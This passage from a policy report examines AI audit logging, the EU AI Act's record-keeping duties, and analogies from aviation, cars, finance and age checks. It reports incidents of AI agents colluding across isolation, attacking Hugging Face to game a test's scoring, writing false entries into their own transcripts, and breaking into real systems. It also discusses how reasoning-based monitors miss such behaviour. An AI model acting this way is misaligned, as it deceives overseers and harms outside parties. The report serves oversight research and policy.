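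Signing genuine material is a more promising defense against these fakes. A broadcaster can attach a C2PA credential to its footage, which a deceiver cannot forge without the broadcaster's secret key. Viewers could then check whether a clip has the signature it should have, instead of searching it for signs of AI. This also depends on the platforms, because viewers cannot check a signature that a platform strips out on upload.

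## Do audit logs make AI developers answerable?

Unlike a watermark, which informs anyone who sees a picture, an audit log is for investigators. After an AI system does harm, the log can help them work out what happened and who was responsible. It can't stop the system from doing harm, but a developer that expects to be investigated may take more care. Both effects depend on whether anyone reads the log and whether outsiders can demand it from an unwilling company.

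### What an AI log contains

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists the usual contents of an AI log: inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. A tool call is a model's request to use other software, such as to search the web or send an email. The version matters because a developer can replace a model overnight. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, adds records from before the system went into use, such as which data trained the model, so that an investigator can trace a bad decision back to the data behind it.

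Human decisions are harder to capture. Suppose an AI system recommends rejecting loans and a bank officer can override it. If the officer accepts 500 recommendations in a row, at two seconds each, nobody is really checking them, but a log of only the system's outputs would not show this. The *Interaction-Trace Gap* paper argues that such logs are inadequate for high-risk uses because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from people not providing the oversight they were supposed to.

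### How a hash chain exposes edits

A company under investigation may want to change its log. A hash chain makes changes visible because each entry includes a hash (the same kind of short code that C2PA uses) of the previous entry.

The following example uses a toy hash that a reader can check by hand. Each new hash is the last three digits of the sum of 37 times the previous hash and 91 times the number in the new entry.

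| Entry | What it records | Number | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input: the applicant's income in thousands | 31 | 000 | 821 |
| 2 | Output: the AI system's credit score | 58 | 821 | 655 |
| 3 | Override: the loan officer's corrected score | 72 | 655 | 787 |

For the second entry, 37 × 821 + 91 × 58 = 35,655, which gives 655.

After a complaint, someone at the bank changes the AI system's score from 58 to 78 to make it look less harsh. The hash of entry 2 should now be 475, so the stored 655 is wrong. The editor can correct that hash, but entry 3 still contains 655. If the editor recalculates entry 3 as well, the last hash becomes 127 instead of 787, and anyone who wrote down 787 beforehand will notice.

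A bank with the only copy of its log could rebuild the whole chain without leaving a trace, so someone outside the bank needs a copy of the latest hash. Sending that hash to an auditor once a day would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about the bank's customers. Real hashes have about 10^77 possible values instead of 1,000, so searching for a false entry with a matching hash is impractical.

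A hash chain protects entries only after the system has written them. It can't show that an entry was true, or that the system recorded everything it did.

### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The log must cover events that help identify risks and major unplanned changes, and that let companies monitor the system in use. Article 12 does not mention hash chains.

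The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Deployers must also monitor the system. Under Article 21, a national authority can demand a provider's logs if it gives its reasons. Logs are useful when someone reads them and an authority can compel access to them, and on paper the Act provides for both.

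But these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment that banned nudification apps postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product's release, so even if the duties had been in force, they would probably not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

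Companies are still waiting for technical standards on what to record. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public comment. According to the German engineering association VDE, the companion covers how to choose which events to log and what deployers need to monitor. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European version of the international standard, gives a planned publication date of June 2027, which would leave companies less than six months before the first duties begin.

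### Flight recorders

Aviation has the longest experience with compulsory logs. The United States began requiring flight data recorders on large airliners in the late 1950s and cockpit voice recorders in the 1960s. Flying has become much safer since then, but better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the recorders.

Flight recorders work within an institution built to use them. After a serious US accident, the National Transportation Safety Board takes the recorders, can subpoena other evidence, and publishes its findings. Under international rules, such investigations are solely to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. US law bars the board from releasing cockpit recordings publicly, although it can publish transcripts. These limits give pilots less reason to resist being recorded.

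Even when investigators read a log quickly and correctly, the officials with the power to act on it can do too little, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Divers recovered the flight data recorder within days, and its data showed that the plane had repeatedly pushed its own nose down. US regulators told pilots how to respond but let the 737 MAX keep flying. In March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after that crash.

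In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and nobody switched it off after landing, so it recorded over the emergency. Congress responded that year by requiring recorders that hold 25 hours.

### Recorders in automated cars

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that drive a car within its motorway lane while the driver does something else. Each car must have a recorder that logs when the system switches on or off, when it signals the driver to take over, and when it makes an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The recorder must survive a crash and resist tampering.

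The main purpose of the car's recorder is to establish whether the person or the car was driving, which is close to the issue of human oversight in the AI Act. It can do this with a few time-stamped events and no video, so it reveals little else about the driver.

The regulation lets national law determine who can access the data. In Germany, authorities that enforce traffic law can demand the data, and so can people who need it for a legal claim after an accident. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or three years if there was an accident. Carmakers have sold few cars with these systems, so there is hardly any evidence yet on whether the recorder settles disputes or makes manufacturers more careful.

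### Brokers and their private messages

US brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can inspect these records. Banks archived their employees' work email and chat, but the archives did not capture the text and WhatsApp messages about business that many employees sent from their own phones.

In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted that this had been common and agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined the bank a further $75 million. Managers who were supposed to enforce the policy had broken it themselves. The SEC also found that JPMorgan had often failed to search employees' phones when answering subpoenas in other investigations, which deprived officials of evidence.

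The SEC then examined the rest of the industry. By September 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had imposed more than $1 billion. In January 2025, another 12 firms agreed to pay the SEC about $63 million. The SEC moved away from such large sweeps after its leadership changed that year.

The archives probably helped hide misconduct, because they looked complete. An official who read every archived email would have found nothing wrong. The duty to keep records still had some value because it covered communications on any device, and the SEC could ask for what was missing. The SEC also rewarded honesty by imposing no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, which reported its own failures in 2024.

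The fines were for failing to keep records, and most of the cases did not allege that the missing messages concealed fraud. The fines are therefore good evidence that people avoid a log they find inconvenient, but weaker evidence about how much harm the log would have prevented if people had used it.

### How OpenAI's records explained the July attack

Records of the attack on Hugging Face existed from the start, but OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until about a week after the attack. Forlini (2026) gives the sequence in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an internal alert on 19 July.

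OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it uses on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but the company was not using them on these agents.

People learned a great deal from the records once they read them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and from transcripts of about 1,300 agents' actions and written reasoning.

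The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, including the 700 or so that joined the attack. By their account, the agents already had a way to produce answers to a cybersecurity test and were mainly trying to learn how it was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. Most people had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but better protection for the answers would not have removed the incentive.

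To check the records for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had created. The entries the investigators found were all small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out better-hidden changes. A log is therefore safer when the system it describes cannot write to it.

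The investigators had no legal power to demand access, and OpenAI set the dates. The two sides limited the investigation to seven questions, which excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. At first it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected itself. After the investigators pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI provided a much broader one, and the investigators substantially revised their findings.

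Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness and stand by their conclusions. They also write that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Air-crash investigators don't face this pressure because their access doesn't depend on an invitation.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Without a legal duty to do so, the companies with the most to hide could decline.

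### A January break-in and a false police tip

Similarly, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, the company found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

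The prospect of an outside reader therefore led to the discovery of something that the company's own search had missed. A company that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum could have lost the January transcript before anyone looked at it.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found no further cases as serious as those four.

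News of a smaller incident took even longer to reach the people affected than news of the OpenAI attack did. On 18 July an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there, suggesting it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the police complained about the delay.

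The police had a record too. They found the tip in the website's files once they knew to look, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to officers. For almost 12 weeks, two organisations each held a record of the event, and the police did not know about it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted forms when it should not have. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic did eventually learn from the log, but it would have learned sooner if it had been required to review such transcripts within, say, a week and to tell anyone affected soon afterwards. California's SB 53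 would probably not have required a report, because the tip injured nobody.

These cases support the view that people learn from a log only if somebody is required to read it. They support compelled access less directly, since OpenAI and Anthropic both let outsiders in voluntarily, after disclosing their incidents. The brokers' case is better evidence of what happens when a company has not disclosed an incident, because the SEC could demand records that the banks had failed to produce.

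None of the AI cases shows much about deterrence. A developer might monitor its agents more carefully if it knew an inspector would read a random sample of transcripts every month, but no government has tried this.

### Is a model's written reasoning reliable evidence?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often log it. The logged reasoning can suggest a motive, which a list of actions usually can't. METR based its conclusion about why the agents attacked Hugging Face largely on this reasoning.

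Anthropic has explained why investigators should be cautious about relying only on a model's written reasoning. In July, it reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, a belief stated repeatedly in its reasoning. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

Anthropic tested the explanation by rerunning the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Researchers restarted the model partway through and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were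 much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

A model's written reasoning can therefore give investigators leads and sometimes an admission, but they should check it against what the model did. A useful log needs a complete record of tool calls, because another computer can often confirm them. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that could block dangerous actions as they happened reliably caught all these behaviours, whereas one that relied on written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

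### Privacy, trade secrets and the cost of reading

Storing logs is cheap. Suppose a company handles a million requests a day and each log entry takes 10 kilobytes. Six months of logs would fill about 1.8 terabytes, which costs roughly $40 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

Reading a transcript closely can be very expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free AI processing from OpenAI, or around $300 per transcript. At that rate, closely reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic flagged would cost about $2.8 billion. The comparison is rough because METR's transcripts were unusually long and the processing was also used for experiments. But no regulator could afford to read everything closely, so most of the work will fall to cheap filters and AI.

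METR's main assistant was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, which makes its analysis harder to trust. It produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model as a second reader or having people check a random sample would reduce this risk.

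Privacy is a stronger reason to limit logs than storage costs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and every stored conversation can leak or end up in court. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because news publishers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. The order lasted until that September and affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the case, including users who had deleted their conversations and had good reason to expect them to be erased.

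A law could reduce the conflict by setting different retention periods for different records. Companies could keep tool calls, model versions and hashes, which reveal relatively little about users, for several years and delete the text of ordinary conversations within months. Internal test runs, where most of this year's serious incidents began, usually contain no customer data, so companies could keep those records in full.

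Trade secrets are easier to protect, because an inspector can read a log without publishing it. OpenAI let METR's investigators read the transcripts unredacted, but limited them to 30 direct quotations from its agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property. The AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to restrict what an inspector may publish, but a much weaker reason to let the company choose which records the inspector sees.

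## What happened when limits were built into cars and websites?

Most technical rules for AI are too new to have a long record. Governments have also tried built-in limits against drunk driving, driving without a seat belt, diesel pollution, and children's use of adult websites and social media, and researchers have measured the results.

### Alcohol ignition interlocks

An alcohol ignition interlock is a breath tester wired to a car's starter. The driver blows into it, and the car will not start if the reading is above a low limit, typically about a quarter of the US legal limit for driving. The driver must also give samples at random times during the journey, so having a sober friend start the car is of little use. If a sample fails while the car is moving, the device records it but does not stop the car, because that would be dangerous. A technician downloads the record every month or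 two and checks for tampering.

US courts and licensing agencies order interlocks for people convicted of drunk driving. The usual alternative, suspending the offender's licence, works only if the offender stops driving, and many do not. In a randomised Maryland trial published in 1999, Kenneth Beck and colleagues assigned nearly 1,400 repeat offenders to either an interlock programme or the ordinary treatment. Those in the programme were about 65% less likely to commit another alcohol-related traffic offence in the first year. A 2011 review of 15 studies by Randy Elder and colleagues found that re-arrests fell by a median of 67% while the device was in the car.

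Once an ignition interlock is removed, re-arrest rates return to roughly those of offenders who never had one. The interlock blocks drunk driving but does not change how much people drink. To address the drinking as well, Florida sent offenders who repeatedly failed the interlock's breath tests to alcohol treatment. Robert Voas and colleagues found in 2016 that these offenders had 32% fewer re-arrests after the device was removed than similar offenders who were not sent to treatment. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

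Many offenders never fit an interlock. Some say they have no car, and others wait out a suspension or drive without a licence. If a third of offenders fit a device that cuts re-arrests by two-thirds, re-arrests across the whole group fall by only about 22%. Washington State extended its requirement to every first offender in 2004, and about a third complied. Anne McCartt and colleagues estimated that re-arrests over two years fell by 12%. The drop was probably smaller than 22% in part because many devices were removed before the two years were up.

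More than 30 states now require interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers, including first offenders. Three national studies linked such laws to fewer deaths or fatal crashes, but their estimates vary widely:

- Emma McGinty and colleagues (2017) found 7% fewer fatal crashes involving a driver over the legal limit.
- Elinore Kaufman and Douglas Wiebe (2016) found 15% fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes.
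- Eric Teoh and colleagues (2021) found 26% fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes than in states with no interlock law.

States that pass strict laws may also police drunk driving harder, so the interlocks may not have caused all of the improvement. Still, the three studies found effects in the same direction as the randomised trial.

An expiring chip licence would resemble an interlock, since both depend on regular renewal. But a court knows the offender's name, can have the car inspected every month and can jail someone who tampers with the device, whereas a chip smuggler may be an unknown shell company abroad. A 67% reduction would also be too small where a single failure could be catastrophic.

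### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

From August 1973, US rules required carmakers to install either automatic protection, such as airbags, or a seat-belt interlock. Nearly all of them chose the interlock. A sensor in each front seat detected weight, and the engine would not start until the person had sat down and then buckled up. Without the required order, drivers could have left the belt permanently fastened behind them. A dog or a heavy bag of groceries could also trigger the sensor, so drivers sometimes had to buckle in their groceries to start the car.

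Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, had observers record belt use in traffic. About 59% of drivers in interlock cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. Some of the unbelted drivers in interlock cars had unbuckled after starting the engine, but many had disabled the system, often by unplugging or cutting a wire.

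The interlock had doubled belt use, and drivers hated it. In October 1974, about 14 months after the first interlock cars appeared, Congress barred regulators from requiring it or any belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. No state required adults to wear a belt at the time. The interlock therefore enforced a rule that no legislature had passed and most drivers did not accept, every time they started the car.

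New York passed the first state seat belt law in 1984, when about 14% of American drivers wore belts. The national figure reached 42% by 1987, 71% by 2000 and about 91% in 2024. A 2001 review by Tho Bella Dinh-Zarr and colleagues found that belt laws raised use by a median of 33 percentage points. Use rose by about 14 points more where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted. In North Carolina, a campaign of checkpoints and publicity in 1993 raised use from about 65% to 81% within months.

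Habits also changed over those four decades, and a milder technical feature helped. Ford introduced a chime that sounded on and off for several minutes if the driver was unbelted. Allan Williams and colleagues found belt use of 76% in Ford cars with the chime and 71% in those without it. This gain was much smaller than the interlock's, but few drivers disabled the chime and Congress did not intervene.

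A seat belt mainly protects the person who wears it, so drivers could come to see its value, but a location check doesn't protect the buyer of an AI chip in that way. The politics also differ, because the seat-belt interlock annoyed millions of voters, while a chip mandate would mostly annoy companies that can afford lobbyists.

### Diesel cars that recognised the test

Carmakers must show that new cars stay within limits for pollutants, including nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. For decades they did this mainly in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds.

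Volkswagen put software that could detect this test in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide. The software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, which reduced wear on parts and let the company avoid more expensive equipment.

The discovery began with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group that expected diesels sold in the United States to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe. It paid a team at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to test three cars in 2013. The team put portable analysers in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California, and took one on a round trip to Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen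 Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit, which showed that it was achievable.

California's regulator repeated the tests and rejected Volkswagen's technical explanations. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after US officials threatened to withhold approval for its next models. The deception has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

US officials had seen the trick before. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over engines that polluted more on the motorway than in the test. Regulators then developed road testing for trucks but kept relying on laboratory tests for cars.

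After the scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions they could not predict. From September 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and the EU later reduced that allowance to about 1.4 times. Roadside measurements have since found that diesels that passed the road test emit much less than the previous generation.

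Regulators had two advantages here that they lack with AI. They could measure nitrogen oxides with a portable instrument, in an agreed unit, and compare the result with a legal limit, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. Engineers also had to write the cheating software, whereas an AI system may behave differently under test without anyone intending it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to fool a test's scoring system.

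### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was writing about the money supply, which central banks had noticed moved with spending and prices. When they tried to use it to steer the economy, banks and their customers changed their behaviour and the link weakened.

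Even apart from Volkswagen's software, European diesels polluted far more on the road than official tests suggested. Between 2000 and 2014 the EU cut its laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides by 84%, from 0.50 to 0.08 grams per kilometre. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated in 2014 that emissions on the road had fallen by only about 40%, and the newest diesels it examined emitted about seven times the limit on average. Carmakers had designed their cars around the test conditions, and some turned the emissions controls down in cold weather, saying this protected the engine.

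The law describes a tendency, which is stronger when people can easily change the measure without changing what it stands for. A count of crash deaths is hard to fake, but a laboratory result from a published test is much easier to engineer, and so is the number of accounts a website has closed.

### Britain's age checks

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required websites that carry pornography to use "highly effective" checks to confirm that visitors are adults. Before then, most sites only asked visitors to click a button saying they were over 18, which is purely a conduct standard. The most common replacement is software that estimates age from a photo of the visitor's face. Other methods use an identity document, a credit card or a phone company's records.

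Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the regulator's first detailed assessment, counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain checked ages, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 did neither.

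Age checks seem to work on the sites that have them. Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a given month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Five children had visited such sites both before and after the rules took effect, and their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8. That sample is far too small to prove that the checks work, but the short visits across the whole panel also suggest that they do.

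The others moved to different sites. Almost half of the pornography sites that the children visited had no age check. One 14-year-old boy, who had used only Pornhub in the first phase of the study, visited 25 sites in the second. Adults moved too. Ofcom examined traffic to 17 sites without age checks and found that ten gained visitors, with one going from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. Since January 2026, the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling, because sites without them have become popular enough to enter the list.

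That gives site owners a strong reason not to comply. A check typically costs about six pence, so even 69 million checks would cost only about £4 million. Losing visitors costs sites more. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, though the data doesn't include people who already had a virtual private network (VPN) running, which routes a connection through another place and can make a British user appear to be abroad.

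By July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites had added age checks or blocked British users. Ofcom had fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. In September, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether the provider of Pornhub, which already had age checks, was meeting its duties.

Few children report using VPNs to get around age checks, although VPNs get most of the attention in public debate. About 25% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. In Ofcom's survey, only 5% said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. The true figure is probably higher, since children may not admit to it. But a child who can find an unchecked site through a search engine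 doesn't need a VPN. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornographic terms, 33% of first-page results led to unprotected sites. Search engines are therefore a point where access could be limited, but the age-check duty does not cover them. Google and Bing have agreed to look for solutions with Ofcom.

Dating apps show that an age check can be in place and still achieve little. In December 2025, 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three largest dating apps, the same share as before the duties began. The December sample had only 118 teenagers, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Several services had been estimating users' ages from their faces without requiring those who looked close to 18 to prove their age another way. They began adding this safety margin after Ofcom intervened.

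### Australia's under-16 rule

In December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The platforms must take "reasonable steps" to enforce the ban, and neither children nor parents face a penalty.

The early results looked impressive. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The total had passed 5 million by June 2026, AdNews reported in *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). Meta alone removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026).

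The regulator also surveyed children, with much less favorable results. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) found that the share of 10-to-15-year-olds with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% just before the rule to 42.1% three months later. The share who used social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

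Australia has roughly 2 million children in that age group, so a fall of ten percentage points means about 200,000 fewer of them had an account. More than 20 accounts were removed for each child who no longer had one. The comparison is rough because the follow-up survey covered only about 1,000 families. Many children also had several accounts, including some they had stopped using, and others opened new ones. Still, judging the rule by the number of accounts removed would have greatly overestimated its effect.

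Other surveys also found small effects. *Why Bans Fail*, a 2026 summary from the University of Chicago based on a survey of 507 Australian teenagers, puts compliance among 14- and 15-year-olds at about 27%. BMJ Group reports that in a separate small study, mostly in New South Wales, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds. Daily use rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, whom the rule does not cover, so the fall among 14- and 15-year-olds may be more meaningful than it looks.

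Few of the children who kept their accounts needed a clever workaround. In eSafety's survey, 50.2% of them said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% said it had wrongly estimated their age, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. VPNs were less common. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* describes how some platforms let a child repeat the same age check until it gave the desired result. The age checks had therefore hardly had a proper trial. The main failure was in how the duty on platforms was carried out, and the remedy for that is enforcement. eSafety has been investigating five platforms since March, and in June the government announced that it would double the maximum fine to A$99 million.

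The survey also found that the share of children who agreed that most children their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. This change might matter more in time, since the Australian rule could change habits over years, as seat belt laws did, if fewer children feel they are missing out. But the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

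Britain plans its own under-16 restriction for spring 2027. *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (Jackson, 2026) reported in October that Ofcom had described what an adequate check would involve. Britain can therefore specify the quality of the checks before the duty starts.

### Four kinds of evasion

People evaded these limits in four ways, which call for different remedies.

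| Type of evasion | Examples | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign to fit the limit | Pornography sites that showed a video until just before any nudity and then asked for the viewer's age | Move the limit, or measure something closer to the harm |
| Perform only when tested | Volkswagen's software | Unannounced tests in ordinary use |
| Move to an uncovered channel | Unchecked pornography sites; a convicted driver borrowing another car | Widen the rule, or apply it at a chokepoint |
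| Disable the feature | Cut wires in the 1974 interlock | Tamper checks, penalties, or a feature people mind less |

Redesign is usually legal, as it was when Nvidia slowed its chips to fit US export limits. It is also the easiest type to correct, because the new design is visible. Ofcom published its concerns about the delayed checks on videos in January 2026, and by April none of the sites in its main sample used such checks.

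Performing only when tested is the most dangerous type of failure because it produces false evidence of success. Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory tests for about six years in the United States, and more tests of the same kind would only have produced more passes. For AI developers, the equivalent of a road test would be inspectors reading random samples of a system's logs without warning.

Moving to an uncovered channel takes no technical skill, so bankers could do it with a private phone and a 14-year-old with a search engine. The analogy with websites is weaker for the largest AI models than for small tools. Anyone can start a pornography site, but few companies can train a leading model, so people who use one have fewer alternatives. Apps that make fake nudes are much more like the unchecked sites, because there are many of them and some operators will ignore any country's rules.

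Whether a feature gets disabled depends partly on how many people want to disable it. A chip is far harder to modify than a seat-belt wire, and only a few buyers would want to try, but those buyers have a great deal of money at stake.

### Who bore the inconvenience, and who measured the result?

The alcohol interlock has lasted for decades, while the seat-belt interlock, which used almost the same idea, lasted barely a year. The biggest difference is whom they inconvenienced. The alcohol interlock inconveniences people convicted by a court, but in return it lets them drive legally instead of losing their licence. The seat-belt interlock inconvenienced every buyer of a new car, including those who would have buckled up anyway.

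In 2021 Congress ordered the road-safety regulator to require technology against drunk driving in all new cars, which would extend the burden from offenders to everyone. The regulator missed its November 2024 deadline for the rule. The technology could succeed if sober drivers never notice it. But Americans make several hundred million car trips a day, so a system that wrongly blocked even one start in 10,000 would strand tens of thousands of people daily.

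Age checks inconvenience adults to protect children. Many adults dislike showing a face or a passport to a pornography site, and compliant sites lose money when those adults leave. The pollution controls in Volkswagen's diesels burdened the company and benefited people breathing the air nearby. Drivers could not see the difference and had no reason to complain.

Export controls on AI chips have the same weakness. A location check directly benefits the government that requires it, but not the buyer. An exporting country could offer buyers something in return, as alcohol interlock schemes do for drivers, such as quicker export licences for those who accept the check. That would appeal to honest data centre operators but do little to persuade a smuggler, just as a convicted drink-driver who means to keep drinking may prefer to drive without a licence.

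Independent measurement determined how soon anyone learned that a feature was failing, though it did not make any of these features work. Police records and roadside observers revealed the effects of both interlocks without relying on carmakers or offenders. Within eight months, a survey in Australia corrected the impression left by the platforms' removal figures. Nobody outside the industry looked closely at how American models of diesel cars performed on the road until 2013, and a study that cost less than a luxury sports car then uncovered the fraud.

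All of these studies counted something common, such as arrests, drivers wearing seat belts or visits to a website. Researchers could also count smuggled chips or unlabelled pictures. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would be rare and might never have happened before, so years without one would be weak evidence that a safeguard works. Regulators would have to rely on near misses, such as AI agents escaping from a test environment, which become known mainly when a developer reports them.

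## Can a technical mandate keep up with the technology?

Lawmakers who write a technical mandate assume that its details will still make sense years later. If they are wrong, the rule stays in force after the technology has changed. In the 1990s, the United States had technical rules on encryption, supercomputers and brokers' records, and each aged differently.

### Weak encryption that outlived its law

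The US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. To sell abroad, software companies built deliberately weak modes into their products. The protocol that protects traffic between browsers and websites gained an "export-grade" mode, with keys of at most 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that only the National Security Agency was supposed to be able to break keys of that size.

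The US government then lifted the restriction in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes a partial relaxation in 1998 and new regulations in January 2000 that let companies export encryption of almost any strength to most buyers. By then the weak mode was in web servers worldwide. Removing it might have cut off a few customers with old browsers, and keeping it seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested it.

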